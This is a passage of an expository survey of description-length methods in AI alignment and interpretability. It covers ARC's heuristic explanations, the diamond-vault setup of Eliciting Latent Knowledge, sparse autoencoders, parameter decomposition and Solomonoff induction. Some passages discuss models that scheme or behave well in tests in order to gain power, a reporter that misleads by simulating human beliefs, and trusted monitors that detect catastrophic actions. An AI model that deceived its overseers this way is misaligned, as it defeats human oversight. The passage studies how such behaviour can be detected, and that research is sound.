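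ARC has also considered explaining the rare event itself. Matolcsi describes a plan to use a weaker, trusted model as a catastrophe detector. Given enough time, it could judge whether any action by a stronger model would be catastrophic, though it would be too slow to check every action in normal use. Researchers could treat the two models as one network and try to explain why it so rarely outputs "catastrophic". But Matolcsi says ARC had no actual plan for tracing that output back through the detector to the relevant parts of the stronger model.

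The plan also needs a precise definition of the inputs the model will receive. A second network could generate them, but that network would have learned from real data, and researchers would have to explain its behavior too.

### Matolcsi's objection

Matolcsi calls the general problem capacity allocation. In the plan he described in 2025, a computer searches for an explanation while the model trains, with a budget equal to some fraction of the training compute. Before the budget runs out, the search has to cover everything that could hide deception. The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his posts to readers who want to understand objections to ARC's plans.

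One of his examples is GPT-2, an early language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason includes the 2008 election and everything that led to it, but none of that is in the network, so an explanation of the network should accept the pairing as a brute fact about the training data. But if a model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to, the explanation should include the reason, because the model might be behaving well in tests as a way to gain power.

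Description length does not separate these cases in the way Matolcsi wants. "The model behaves nicely" and "the model wants power and behaves nicely in tests" predict the same test results, and the first is shorter. In other cases the search might go too far and derive Newton's law of gravity for a network that has learned only separate facts about apples and the Moon. Matolcsi also expects networks to have many other quirks that are unrelated to safety and would take a lot of work to explain.

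One commenter replied that training already solves a similar problem. By reducing its loss, a language model learns to memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack" but to look for a common pattern in falling apples and falling pears. With the right score, a search for explanations might make the same tradeoffs. It would then not record deception as a brute fact, because the model did not learn it as one.

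Matolcsi was not persuaded. Training devotes a network's capacity to whatever improves its performance, but hidden scheming may not affect performance, and mentioning it may not simplify the description. He saw no score that would make the search explain the scheming anyway without using up its budget on all the other details that don't affect performance.

An ARC researcher initially defended the more limited goal of building a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works on neural networks. The researcher thought this would be useful even if Matolcsi's objections to the larger plan held. Matolcsi asked for a useful application that could avoid the question of brute facts. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic application could avoid it, because any model that poses a serious alignment problem will have learned from real data. The researcher still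 expected the question to be easier once ARC had working explanations, but thought it was worth studying the question while developing them.

Christiano, now ARC's executive director, gave a more ambitious answer in 2026. ARC had once expected to accept some facts about a network's computation without explanation, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns. He wrote that this was worrying because "the model tells the truth" might then be accepted without explanation too. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For example, it wants to use a chess network's weights to calculate how much less often the network beats a particular opponent after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games.

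An explanation could then assume brute facts only about the outside world, where Christiano prefers the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of a network. The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so assuming it as a fact about the data would take a very large number of bits. Counting bits helps here because it gives a reason to derive the good behavior from simpler facts instead of assuming it.

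This works only if ARC can explain the computation. Christiano's plan requires a single explanation about as large as the network, and ARC does not yet have an adequate one for a network with 432 parameters. He also says that a question that takes n bits to specify may need n more bits of explanation. Specifying a one-in-a-million trigger takes about 20 bits, which is negligible next to a trillion parameters, but someone still has to find those bits.

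The best evidence that this kind of estimate suits rare events comes from random networks, where Wu and colleagues found that their method's advantage over sampling grows as the event becomes less probable. ARC hopes eventually to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without having seen an example, and then to train the model to reduce that estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Matolcsi puts the chance that the ambitious plan works at roughly zero.

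### Compression and honest answers

ARC had already studied whether compression could favor honesty. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

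Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ if a thief tampers with the camera so skillfully that nobody watching could tell. The training data do not include such cases because people cannot label them correctly.

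The training answers therefore take the same number of bits with either reporter, so the choice depends on which reporter is shorter. The translator can be the longer one, even though the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world. The simulator's length does not depend on the predictor, while the translator's grows as the predictor's concepts become more remote from human ones. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, for instance, the translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond.

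Christiano and colleagues then considered using the reporter to compress the predictor. A translator gives sensible answers only if each part of the predictor represents what the translator assumes it does, so knowing the translator greatly narrows down what the predictor could be. Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, but a certain reporter works with only eight possible predictors. Anyone who has the reporter can identify the predictor with 3 more bits, a saving of 997. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it works with many more predictors and saves less.

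This can be enough to favor the translator. Suppose the translator takes 20,000 bits to describe, the simulator takes 5,000, and the predictor takes a million. If the translator determines nearly all of the predictor's bits, the total with the translator is little more than 20,000 bits. The total with the simulator is far larger, because most of the predictor's bits still have to be stated separately.

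The counterexample is a predictor with a short description. A predictor that applies a few laws of physics to an enormous number of atoms might take only 1,000 bits to describe. The translator then cannot save more than 1,000 bits, so its total is at least 20,000, while the simulator's is at most 6,000. A human simulator could even use about 1,000 bits to store a description of the predictor, and give nonsensical answers when paired with any other. It would then work with only one predictor, as a translator might.

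They also suggested shortening the translator by stating that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, then searching for a definition that fits, instead of specifying which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. The main difficulty is that the search might find the human simulator unless there is a simple way to exclude it. They did not know whether there is one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, as well as an entrant called "P", proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state would contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but ideally not enough to reconstruct the video and work out what a person would believe.

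ARC's counterexample is that the best compression might simulate a person. The compressor could compute the probability that someone watching the video would assign to each possible set of answers, and give the more probable sets shorter codewords. If that person would be certain the diamond was safe, the answer would take no bits, and the compressed state would not record the theft. This code is shorter than any code that would help an honest translator, because it omits everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a person.

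ARC was not sure such a code is computationally feasible, because the most obvious way to construct it requires listing every possible world. ARC expected the best compressor in practice to translate directly in some places and do something closer to simulating a person in others. The reporter might then be honest about some questions and not others, and no one could tell which from the length of the code.

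## Interpretability methods that minimize description length

ARC's predictors and reporters were hypothetical, but other researchers have applied description length to real networks. They use it to choose or train tools that break a network into parts people can study one at a time. A network can be divided in countless ways, and description length gives researchers a criterion for choosing among them. The result depends on whether they describe the network's activations, its weights or its whole computation.

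### Sparse autoencoders

The activations at one layer of a network form a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a large dictionary of features, each of which stands for a direction in the space of activations. It approximates the list by adding up the directions of the few features that are active, each multiplied by its strength. Researchers usually train SAEs to reconstruct the activations accurately with as few active features as possible. They use sparsity as a stand-in for how easy the features are to understand, since human ratings are too slow and expensive to include in training.

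Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed counting bits instead of active features. They imagine a sender who wants to tell a receiver what a network's activations are. The sender transmits the dictionary once. Then, for each token (a word or part of a word), the sender names the active features and gives their strengths. The dictionary does not get longer as the data grow, so they leave it out of the count. If L0 features out of D are active, and each strength takes B bits, a token takes at most about

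L0 × (B + log2 D)

bits. One published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token. With 7 bits for each strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376.

At the other extreme, the dictionary could be a lookup table with a separate feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this description takes 13,993 bits per token, but they appear to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Identifying the feature takes 1,999 bits and specifying its strength takes 7, for a total of 2,006. At 2,006 bits, the lookup table's description is still longer than the SAE's, though by a much smaller margin, and the SAE loses about 7 percent of the variation in the activations. A worse problem for the lookup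 table is that its dictionary would have about 10^602 entries, which the count ignores.

### Why sparsity favors splitting

A penalty on the number of active features favors the lookup table, because it activates one feature instead of 65. The same pressure produces feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Researchers have found SAEs with dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

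Ayonrinde and colleagues explain this with two directions, A and B, that are sometimes present together. Two features are enough to describe them, but an SAE could instead have three, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. At most one of the three is ever active, so splitting always reduces the average number of active features, but it does not always reduce the number of bits. Suppose A and B are each present on 10 percent of tokens.

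| How often A and B occur together | Features | Average number active | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of tokens | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1 percent of tokens | 3 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8 percent of tokens | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8 percent of tokens | 3 | 0.12 | 0.685 |

A feature for the combination of A and B makes the description shorter if they usually occur together and longer if they coincide only by chance, as in the first two rows.

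These figures assume that the sender encodes each feature separately. With a joint code, two features and three would take exactly the same number of bits, 0.938 in the first case and 0.680 in the second. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out joint codes because they want people to be able to understand each feature without keeping track of all the others, a property they call independent additivity. The preference against needless splitting therefore comes partly from this requirement about human understanding.

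They allow one exception, for features arranged in a tree. Since every bird is an animal, the sender can first state whether the "animal" feature is active, and mention "bird" only if it is. If 20 percent of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the tree takes 0.922 bits per token, while separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.938. The tree is never sparser, because a bird activates two features in it instead of one.

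To test the method, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits. They compared those that restored the images equally well, rounding the strengths to about 5 bits each. The features of the widest SAEs looked like whole digits copied from the data, and those of the narrowest looked like small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes shared by many digits. This is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by eye, and the images are far simpler than a language model's activations. They also used description length only to choose among trained SAEs, and left it to future work to train SAEs directly on it.

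### Describing the weights

A network's weights carry out its computation, and its activations are the results. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a short description of the weights a network uses on each input. They treat all the weights as one long vector and split it into a sum of vectors called components, each of which should match one mechanism. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in small changes to many neurons across several layers. If one component contains all those changes, removing it should affect the output only when the network needs that fact.

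Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components with three loss terms:

- **Faithfulness** penalizes any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. This is stricter than matching the network's outputs, which very different weights can also do.
- **Minimality** concerns how many components each input needs. The method estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps only the few with the largest effects, and trains those to reproduce the output by themselves.
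- **Simplicity** penalizes components whose matrices have a high rank. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million entries, but if its rank is one, 3,840 numbers determine all of them.

Braun and colleagues tested this on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network passed 40 input features through a 10-dimensional layer. The components they recovered pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match), but were about 6 percent too small. Standard matrix factorizations could have found at most 10 components.

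Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron had to help with several functions. APD produced a component for each function, though some components also computed part of another function. The researchers then removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed when the component for the function in use remained, but the error rose sharply when it was among those removed. The results were similar but less clean when the researchers spread the neurons over two layers.

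*Interpretability in Parameter Space* argues that attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) should avoid feature splitting. A sparse autoencoder can always add narrower features, but APD's components must add up to the original weights, so extra components would make the sum wrong. The method required too much computation for larger networks because each component could be as large as the network itself. It also often needed extensive tuning to find the right components.

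### From toy models to a language model

Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which needs less compute. It divides each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A second network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method weakens the unimportant subcomponents by random amounts, and the output should stay the same.

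Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that random weakening is too lenient a test. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of weakenings. The adversary must leave a subcomponent with an importance of 1 fully on, but it can set one with an importance of 0 anywhere between fully on and fully off.

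They explain the need for such a strict test with another lookup table. Suppose each training example has its own component, which reproduces the network's output on that example and counts as unimportant on all others. A final component, which never counts as important, makes up the difference between their sum and the original weights. Each input then needs only one component, but one learns nothing from the components about how the network works. APD's requirement that the components sum to the original weights therefore doesn't exclude lookup tables. This one fails the strict test because unimportant components may be left on in any combination, and they then interfere with the output.

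VPD has five loss terms:

| Term | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when the adversary weakens unimportant subcomponents | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when the weakening is random | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Every important subcomponent on every token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
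| Remainder | Any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights | 10,000,000 |

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the frequency term partly by counting bits. Errors in a subcomponent's numbers matter more when the network uses it more often, so those numbers have to be more precise. The number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, one subcomponent that is important on 500 has a penalty of about 4,480, while two that are important on 250 each have a combined penalty of about 3,990. The lower penalty favors separating two unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix.

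The total loss is not a code length, though, because its five terms have different units, and the weights in the last column determine how they trade off against each other. Bushnaq and colleagues say the weight for importance often needs tuning. If it is too high, the decomposition no longer reproduces the network well, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are important at once.

### What the decomposition found

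VPD divided 24 matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out the parameters that convert tokens to activations and back. About 10,000 of the subcomponents were in use after the decomposition was trained, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for each token.

These 205 subcomponents contain between 1 and 3 percent as many numbers as the original matrices, so the description of what the network uses on one token is short. The description of the whole network is not obviously shorter, because writing out all 10,000 subcomponents would take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million for the original matrices. The description must also specify which subcomponents each token needs, which takes about 2,700 bits per token at 13.3 bits per subcomponent. The network that predicts the importances could supply this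 information instead, but judging by its listed dimensions, it has roughly 500 million parameters, far more than the model it helps explain.

The table below shows how well the language model predicts text with different subcomponents left on. The figures are average code lengths, converted to bits from the nats that Bushnaq and colleagues use.

| What is left on | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| The original network | 3.91 |
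| All subcomponents | 3.92 |
| The important subcomponents and random fractions of the others | 4.10 |
| Only the important subcomponents | 4.24 |

The original network had reached the level in the last row after about 12 percent of its training, so the gap between the first and last rows is larger than it may look. The short description is missing most of what the network learned in the other 88 percent.

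### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. A cross-layer transcoder also contributes to the outputs of later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with both kinds by replacing part of each of the four layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD degraded the model's predictions less, under each of three ways of counting them.

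The comparison favored VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on one layer at a time. When the researchers trained all the methods on the final output, VPD no longer performed best. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer added about 0.33 bits per token, compared with about 0.6 for VPD.

However, those transcoders worked well only on the kind of input they were trained on. In training, each layer's transcoder received the original network's activations. When the transcoders instead received the output of earlier transcoders, including its errors, they added between 4 and 5 bits per token. Transcoders trained on these flawed inputs did badly when they received the original activations, apparently because they had learned to compensate for each other's errors. VPD added between 0.5 and 0.6 bits per token in every case.

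VPD also didn't show the usual sign of feature splitting. The number of available subcomponents grew eightfold across four runs, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. In another test, 57 percent of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in VPD.

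The second test is less convincing than the first, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, the directions that subcomponents write to had an average similarity of 0.48 with their closest counterparts, compared with 0.81 for single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. They think there may be many equally good decompositions of the same network. If so, minimizing this loss does not single out one explanation, much as default logic does not single out one extension.

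### Grouping the pieces

A mechanism may involve several matrices, so VPD's subcomponents sometimes have to be put back together. Bushnaq and colleagues do this by minimizing a cost based on MDL. If there are k groups, and group i is important on s_i tokens and has a total rank of r_i, the cost is

Σ s_i (log2 k + α r_i)

Each time a group is important, naming it takes log2 k bits, and describing its contents takes a number of bits proportional to its rank. The number α determines how much the contents count toward the total. The method starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups, with some randomness to avoid getting stuck, until further merging would increase the total description length.

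Merging two subcomponents lets the description name one group instead of two when both are important, but it also means including both when only one is important. Suppose there are 10,000 groups and the two subcomponents are equally common. If each is important in half the cases where the other is, merging them shortens the description only if α is below about 6.6. If the overlap is 90 percent, merging shortens it for any α up to about 60. The researchers did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis because they found most subcomponents understandable without grouping.

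### Which description should be short?

Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of a model's computation, including the nonlinear steps at which its parts interact. SAEs give short descriptions of activations, and the researchers' own method, VPD, gives short descriptions of the weights in use. They regard the description length of the weights as "merely a proxy" for that of the computation.

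Rank can be a misleading proxy for simplicity. In a toy network, eight separate circuits can fit into a single rank-one matrix, which then has the same rank as any one of the circuits although it does eight different jobs. The frequency term helps here, but the researchers say there may be other failures they have not identified. They have no general, principled measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they call finding one an open problem. Braun and colleagues had noted a related problem, that the same computation can have a higher total rank if the network spreads it over several layers.

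The diagrams they draw to explain particular predictions are also incomplete. They show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone.

### A framework for comparing explanations

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a more general account of what should be short. They represent a network as a diagram of boxes connected by wires, in which each box performs some computation. An explanation gives each box a description that people can understand. Its score is a two-part code:

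L(explanation) + L(network's behavior given the explanation)

They call the first part complexity and the second faithfulness, meaning the bits needed to correct the explanation's errors. Ordinary MDL adds the two because nobody knows in advance how much of the data is noise. Researchers don't face this uncertainty with a trained network, because they can inspect all of it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore let the user decide how much error is acceptable, then look for the least complex explanation within that limit.

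To meet the limit, the description of each box has to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that box does. Matching the network's final output is not enough. Without this requirement, one could describe every box as "a mathematical function", which is true and short but not useful.

The length of a human explanation is hard to measure, so Gauderis and colleagues use an upper bound with two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the diagram and the contents of its boxes. Interpretation complexity is the number needed to translate those contents into terms a person understands.

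In one example, representation complexity is calculated for a small classifier that identifies an animal and its color from 64 input features. Each box or wire takes 16 bits, and each number inside a box takes 8.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Numbers | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A shared box that feeds both answers | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate paths for animal and color | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

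The diagram with separate paths has the shortest description and is also the easiest to follow. Its description is shorter than the shared box's no matter how many bits each kind of part takes, because it has fewer parts of both kinds. But if each box or wire took 75 bits instead of 16, the single box would have the shortest description.

A shorter diagram might have boxes that are harder to understand. To account for this, Gauderis and colleagues use a parsimony criterion that accepts a new diagram only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. Separating the paths saves 80 bits compared with the shared box, so the change would fail the criterion if the new boxes took 100 more bits to explain to someone.

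Nobody knows how to measure those 100 bits. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that complexity is subjective and depends on the interpreter's goals, prior beliefs and ability to compute. They prove that compression always improves the explanation if the code gives shorter codewords to diagrams that are easier to interpret. But designing such a code requires knowing which diagrams are easier to interpret. They find some support in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand most of the important behavior of an intelligent system, though they do not assume it in their proofs. They have not yet tested the framework on a trained network.

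### Are shorter descriptions more useful?

The evidence about usefulness to people is mostly indirect. Ayonrinde and colleagues did not collect human ratings, and hoped that description length would make them less necessary. That would be reasonable only if description length were known to agree with human ratings. Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model as a judge. They gave it several passages that activated the same subcomponent and one that did not, and it had to identify the one that did not. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

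VPD's subcomponents did about as well on this test as transcoders trained one layer at a time, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. These results held only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, which they considered noise. The test measures whether a language model can detect something the passages have in common, not whether a person who studied the subcomponent would understand what it does.

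The evidence about interventions is better, but it does not always favor the shorter description. In one case study, Bushnaq and colleagues examined how the model closes a bracket. Given "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to ">" as the next token. The smallest set of subcomponents they found that still predicts ">" when all the others are off has 14 members. Removing two of these from the full model lowered the probability to 0.046, so the short explanation does include parts that matter.

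But the same 14 subcomponents failed completely when an adversary could leave some of the others partly on. For the similar prompt "< u", an explanation trained to withstand the adversary needed 162 subcomponents. The short explanation shows the main path, while the longer one is better for predicting what happens when someone changes other parts of the network. The adversary and the random weakening expose VPD to many such changes during training, which is probably also why it was stable in the comparison with transcoders.

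Even the full decomposition withstands only limited attacks. The adversary could change the model's predictions by about 1.2 bits per token after 20 search steps, and by 58 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete resistance is desirable, because an adversary can combine tiny effects from many inactive circuits that hardly ever matter together. Leaving those circuits out makes the description much shorter and changes its predictions only in extremely rare cases. That is a good tradeoff for most purposes, but ARC is worried about the rare cases.

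The researchers also used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output so that the model would predict an "o" next, making a surprised face. They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that makes a small adjustment to the weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples caused less unwanted change near emoticons than the manual edit did, but more in the rest of the data. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures.

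Bushnaq and colleagues describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model had several subcomponents devoted to emoticons. They think manual editing may be most useful when labeled examples are hard to obtain. LoRA also benefited from the decomposition in this experiment, because the researchers used the emoticon subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples.

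## How the choice of language changes the score

Anyone who scores explanations in bits has to decide how many bits each part of a description takes. For the small classifier that identifies animals and their colors, assigning more bits to boxes and wires changed which diagram scored best. Hilton's logic circuit is simple enough to show exactly how changing the language affects the score.

Hilton assumed that each gate was equally likely to be AND or OR. But a gate with two inputs can receive four combinations of TRUE and FALSE, and it can output TRUE or FALSE for each, so there are 2^4, or 16, possible gates. They include XOR, which outputs TRUE when its inputs differ, and a gate that always outputs TRUE. If all 16 are equally likely, specifying a gate takes 4 bits instead of 1.

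| Explanation | Total bits, AND and OR only | Total bits, all 16 gates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 107.25 | 110.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOTs | 107.17 | 125.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of gates | 23 | 47 |

The pattern of NOTs still adds 15 bits, but it no longer saves any. A gate drawn from all 16 is equally likely to output TRUE or FALSE whatever its inputs are, so two gates with opposite inputs are no more likely to disagree than any other two. In the full explanation, each of seven gates in the bottom half has to be the one gate out of 16 that mirrors its counterpart in the top half. Specifying these seven gates takes 28 bits, on top of 4 for the final OR and 15 for the NOTs.

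The full explanation still has the shortest total by a wide margin, but the ranking of the others changes. Adding the pattern of NOTs now makes the total 15 bits longer, whereas with only AND and OR it made the total very slightly shorter.

The figure of 47 also depends on the language. A gate that can be any of the 16 can include the effect of any NOT on its input wires, so the language doesn't need NOTs. Without them, the full explanation would take 32 bits.

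One can also design a language to fit the answer. Suppose it has a symbol that means "this circuit, joined by an OR to its own negation", and half of the circuits in the reference class use it. Stating that Hilton's circuit is one of them takes about one bit and leaves nothing to explain. But at least half of all circuits in this class always output TRUE, so the behavior is hardly surprising in the first place.

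In other languages the full explanation is longer than the explanation that the final gate is OR. Engineers sometimes build two copies of a circuit as a safeguard, so suppose the reference class consists of circuits whose two halves nearly always have the same gates, and the chance that a given pair is opposite is 1 in 16,384 (2^14). The seven opposite pairs then take 14 bits each, and the full explanation takes 1 + 15 + 98 = 114 bits. The explanation that the final gate is OR still takes 107.25 bits.

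Hilton has acknowledged the problem. When a reader asked why the final OR gate took one bit, he replied that the count reflected a "somewhat arbitrary" decision to consider only AND and OR. He called the arbitrariness of the reference class an obstacle to making surprise accounting formal, and said ARC wanted to allow explanations that use other reference classes, combine several, or rely on subjective ones that match no precise set of probabilities. ARC was preparing a paper on these issues in 2024, but he said the core issue was still unresolved. ARC does not appear to have published a solution since.

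The same reader pointed out that an explanation also has to identify the gate it is about. Picking one gate out of 15 takes another 3.9 bits. Hilton's score omits these bits because it measures how improbable a fact is, not how many bits it takes to identify that fact.

The choice of language also affects ARC's later work. *A computational no-coincidence principle* estimates how likely a reversible circuit is to have a certain property by chance. A reversible circuit never turns two different inputs into the same output, and the estimate treats it as a random rearrangement of its possible inputs. ARC notes that the actual probability for a randomly chosen circuit is much higher. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit has the property.

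### Green, grue and computers built to order

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar difficulty in 1955. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. But "emeralds are green" implies that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, while "emeralds are grue" implies that it will be blue.

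In the 64-word language for rules about birds, "emeralds are green" would take 13 bits. The language has no word for grue, so the rival hypothesis needs a second rule, that emeralds first examined after 2029 are blue. If the date condition takes one more 6-bit word, the two rules take 32 bits. Neither hypothesis has any exceptions so far, so the green hypothesis is 19 bits shorter.

Now suppose other people have no words for green and blue. Instead they have "grue" and "bleen", which is grue with the two colors exchanged. They can say that emeralds are grue in 13 bits. To say that emeralds are green, they have to say that emeralds are grue except for those first examined after 2029, which are bleen. This takes 32 bits, 19 more. The date in our definition of "grue" doesn't count against it, because in their language "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date.

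Computer programs have the same problem, as Neth points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while his program that prints ten zeros and then ones takes six. After ten zeros, the shorter program predicts another zero. But a different language could have a basic command for "ten zeros, then ones" and no simple way to print only zeros. The shorter program in that language would predict a one, even though both languages can express every program.

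Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a more extreme example. If you toss a coin a million times, the shortest program that prints the results on an ordinary universal computer is almost certainly about a million bits long. Müller then defines a second computer that prints those same results when its program is the single digit 0. If the program begins with 1, the computer ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is also universal, and the ordinary computer's programs need only one extra bit to run on it, but the Kolmogorov complexity of the coin tosses is now one bit.

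### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The invariance theorem limits how much an explanation's description length can differ between two universal languages, since a program in one language will run in the other if an interpreter is included. Suppose one explanation is g bits shorter than another in language A. It will also be shorter in language B if an interpreter for A written in B and an interpreter for B written in A total fewer than g bits.

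Differences between short explanations rarely pass this test. The margin is 84 bits for the full explanation of Hilton's circuit, 38 for the Quaker rule over the Republican rule, and 19 for green over grue. Interpreters for ordinary programming languages take many thousands of bits. For Müller's two computers, one interpreter takes a single bit, but the other takes about a million because it has to contain the record of the tosses.

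With enough data, the bits saved by a good explanation exceed the length of the interpreters that translate between languages. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, a code that fits this bias saves about 530 bits in 1,000 tosses and 5.3 million bits in 10 million tosses, while the interpreters stay the same length. The choice of language therefore does less harm in statistics, where the data can keep growing, than in explaining one particular circuit.

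Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction* that the guarantee depends on which choice comes first. If we choose two computers and then examine longer and longer strings, the difference in complexity per digit shrinks toward zero. But if we choose the string first, we can find two computers on which its complexity differs by any number of bits. The second case applies to someone who already has a favorite explanation and is looking for a language to score it in.

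### Does a preference for short programs lead to the truth?

Some defenders of Kolmogorov complexity make the stronger claim that preferring short programs provably leads to good predictions, whatever universal computer one uses.

The argument concerns a method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. If a universal computer is given a program made of random bits, any given program of length L turns up with probability 2^(−L), so the computer is more likely to print strings that have short programs. The method predicts the next digit of a string by comparing the probabilities of the two possible continuations. If the shortest program for one continuation takes 20 bits and the shortest for the other takes 30, the first is roughly 1,000 times as probable (ignoring longer programs).

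In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates the data, this method's total expected error, measured in bits, stays below a fixed limit however long the sequence continues. Its predictions therefore quickly approach the true probabilities. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity and are reliable in essentially every case, so preferring simplicity is reliable.

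*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) replies that this argument's conclusion only restates its assumptions. This reply relies on a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter published in 2013. The theorem shows that the class of Solomonoff predictors, one for each universal computer, is identical to the class of Bayesian predictors that give every computable hypothesis some prior probability and average the hypotheses' predictions. ("Computable" has a slightly weakened sense here, and the prior has to be computable in that sense too.) Choosing a universal computer is therefore the same as choosing a prior.

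The premises then become that the predictors assume a computable process generates the data, and that they are reliable when one does. Both are true, but they don't connect simplicity with truth.

The proof of reliability doesn't depend on simplicity either. Suppose a Bayesian gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of 1/1,024. The probability of any data, averaged over all the hypotheses according to their priors, is then at least 1/1,024 of their probability under the true hypothesis. Encoding the data with this average therefore takes at most 10 more bits (log2 1,024) than encoding them with the true hypothesis, even for an endless sequence. The same calculation works whether the prior favors short hypotheses, long ones or an arbitrary selection, as long as the list of hypotheses includes the true one.

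Sterkenburg adds that one can describe exactly the same predictors without mentioning program length. One can draw the bits of the random program from many distributions other than fair coin tosses and still get the same class of predictors, even though a shorter program is then not always more probable.

The choice of language still matters in practice despite this criticism. The calculation gives a limit of 10 bits for a prior of 1/1024 and 10,000 bits for a prior of 2^(−10,000). A language in which the true hypothesis is short leads to good predictions sooner. This is a reason to choose a language suited to the data, which requires assumptions about the data, but not to trust short descriptions in general.

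The remaining assumption, that the world is computable, can also be questioned. The statistician Mark Schervish joked that, as far as he knew, nature does not share statisticians' limits on computing. Sterkenburg finds computability more plausible as a limit on the prediction methods people can use than as a claim about the world. But in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already argued that no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

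### A dilemma between agreement and computability

Putnam's argument constructs a sequence that defeats a given prediction method. Each digit is a 1 if the method, having seen the earlier digits, gives 1 a probability below one-half, and a 0 otherwise. If the method is computable, so is the sequence, because one can generate it by running the method and applying this rule. Yet the method never gives the correct next digit a probability above one-half, so it never does better than guessing.

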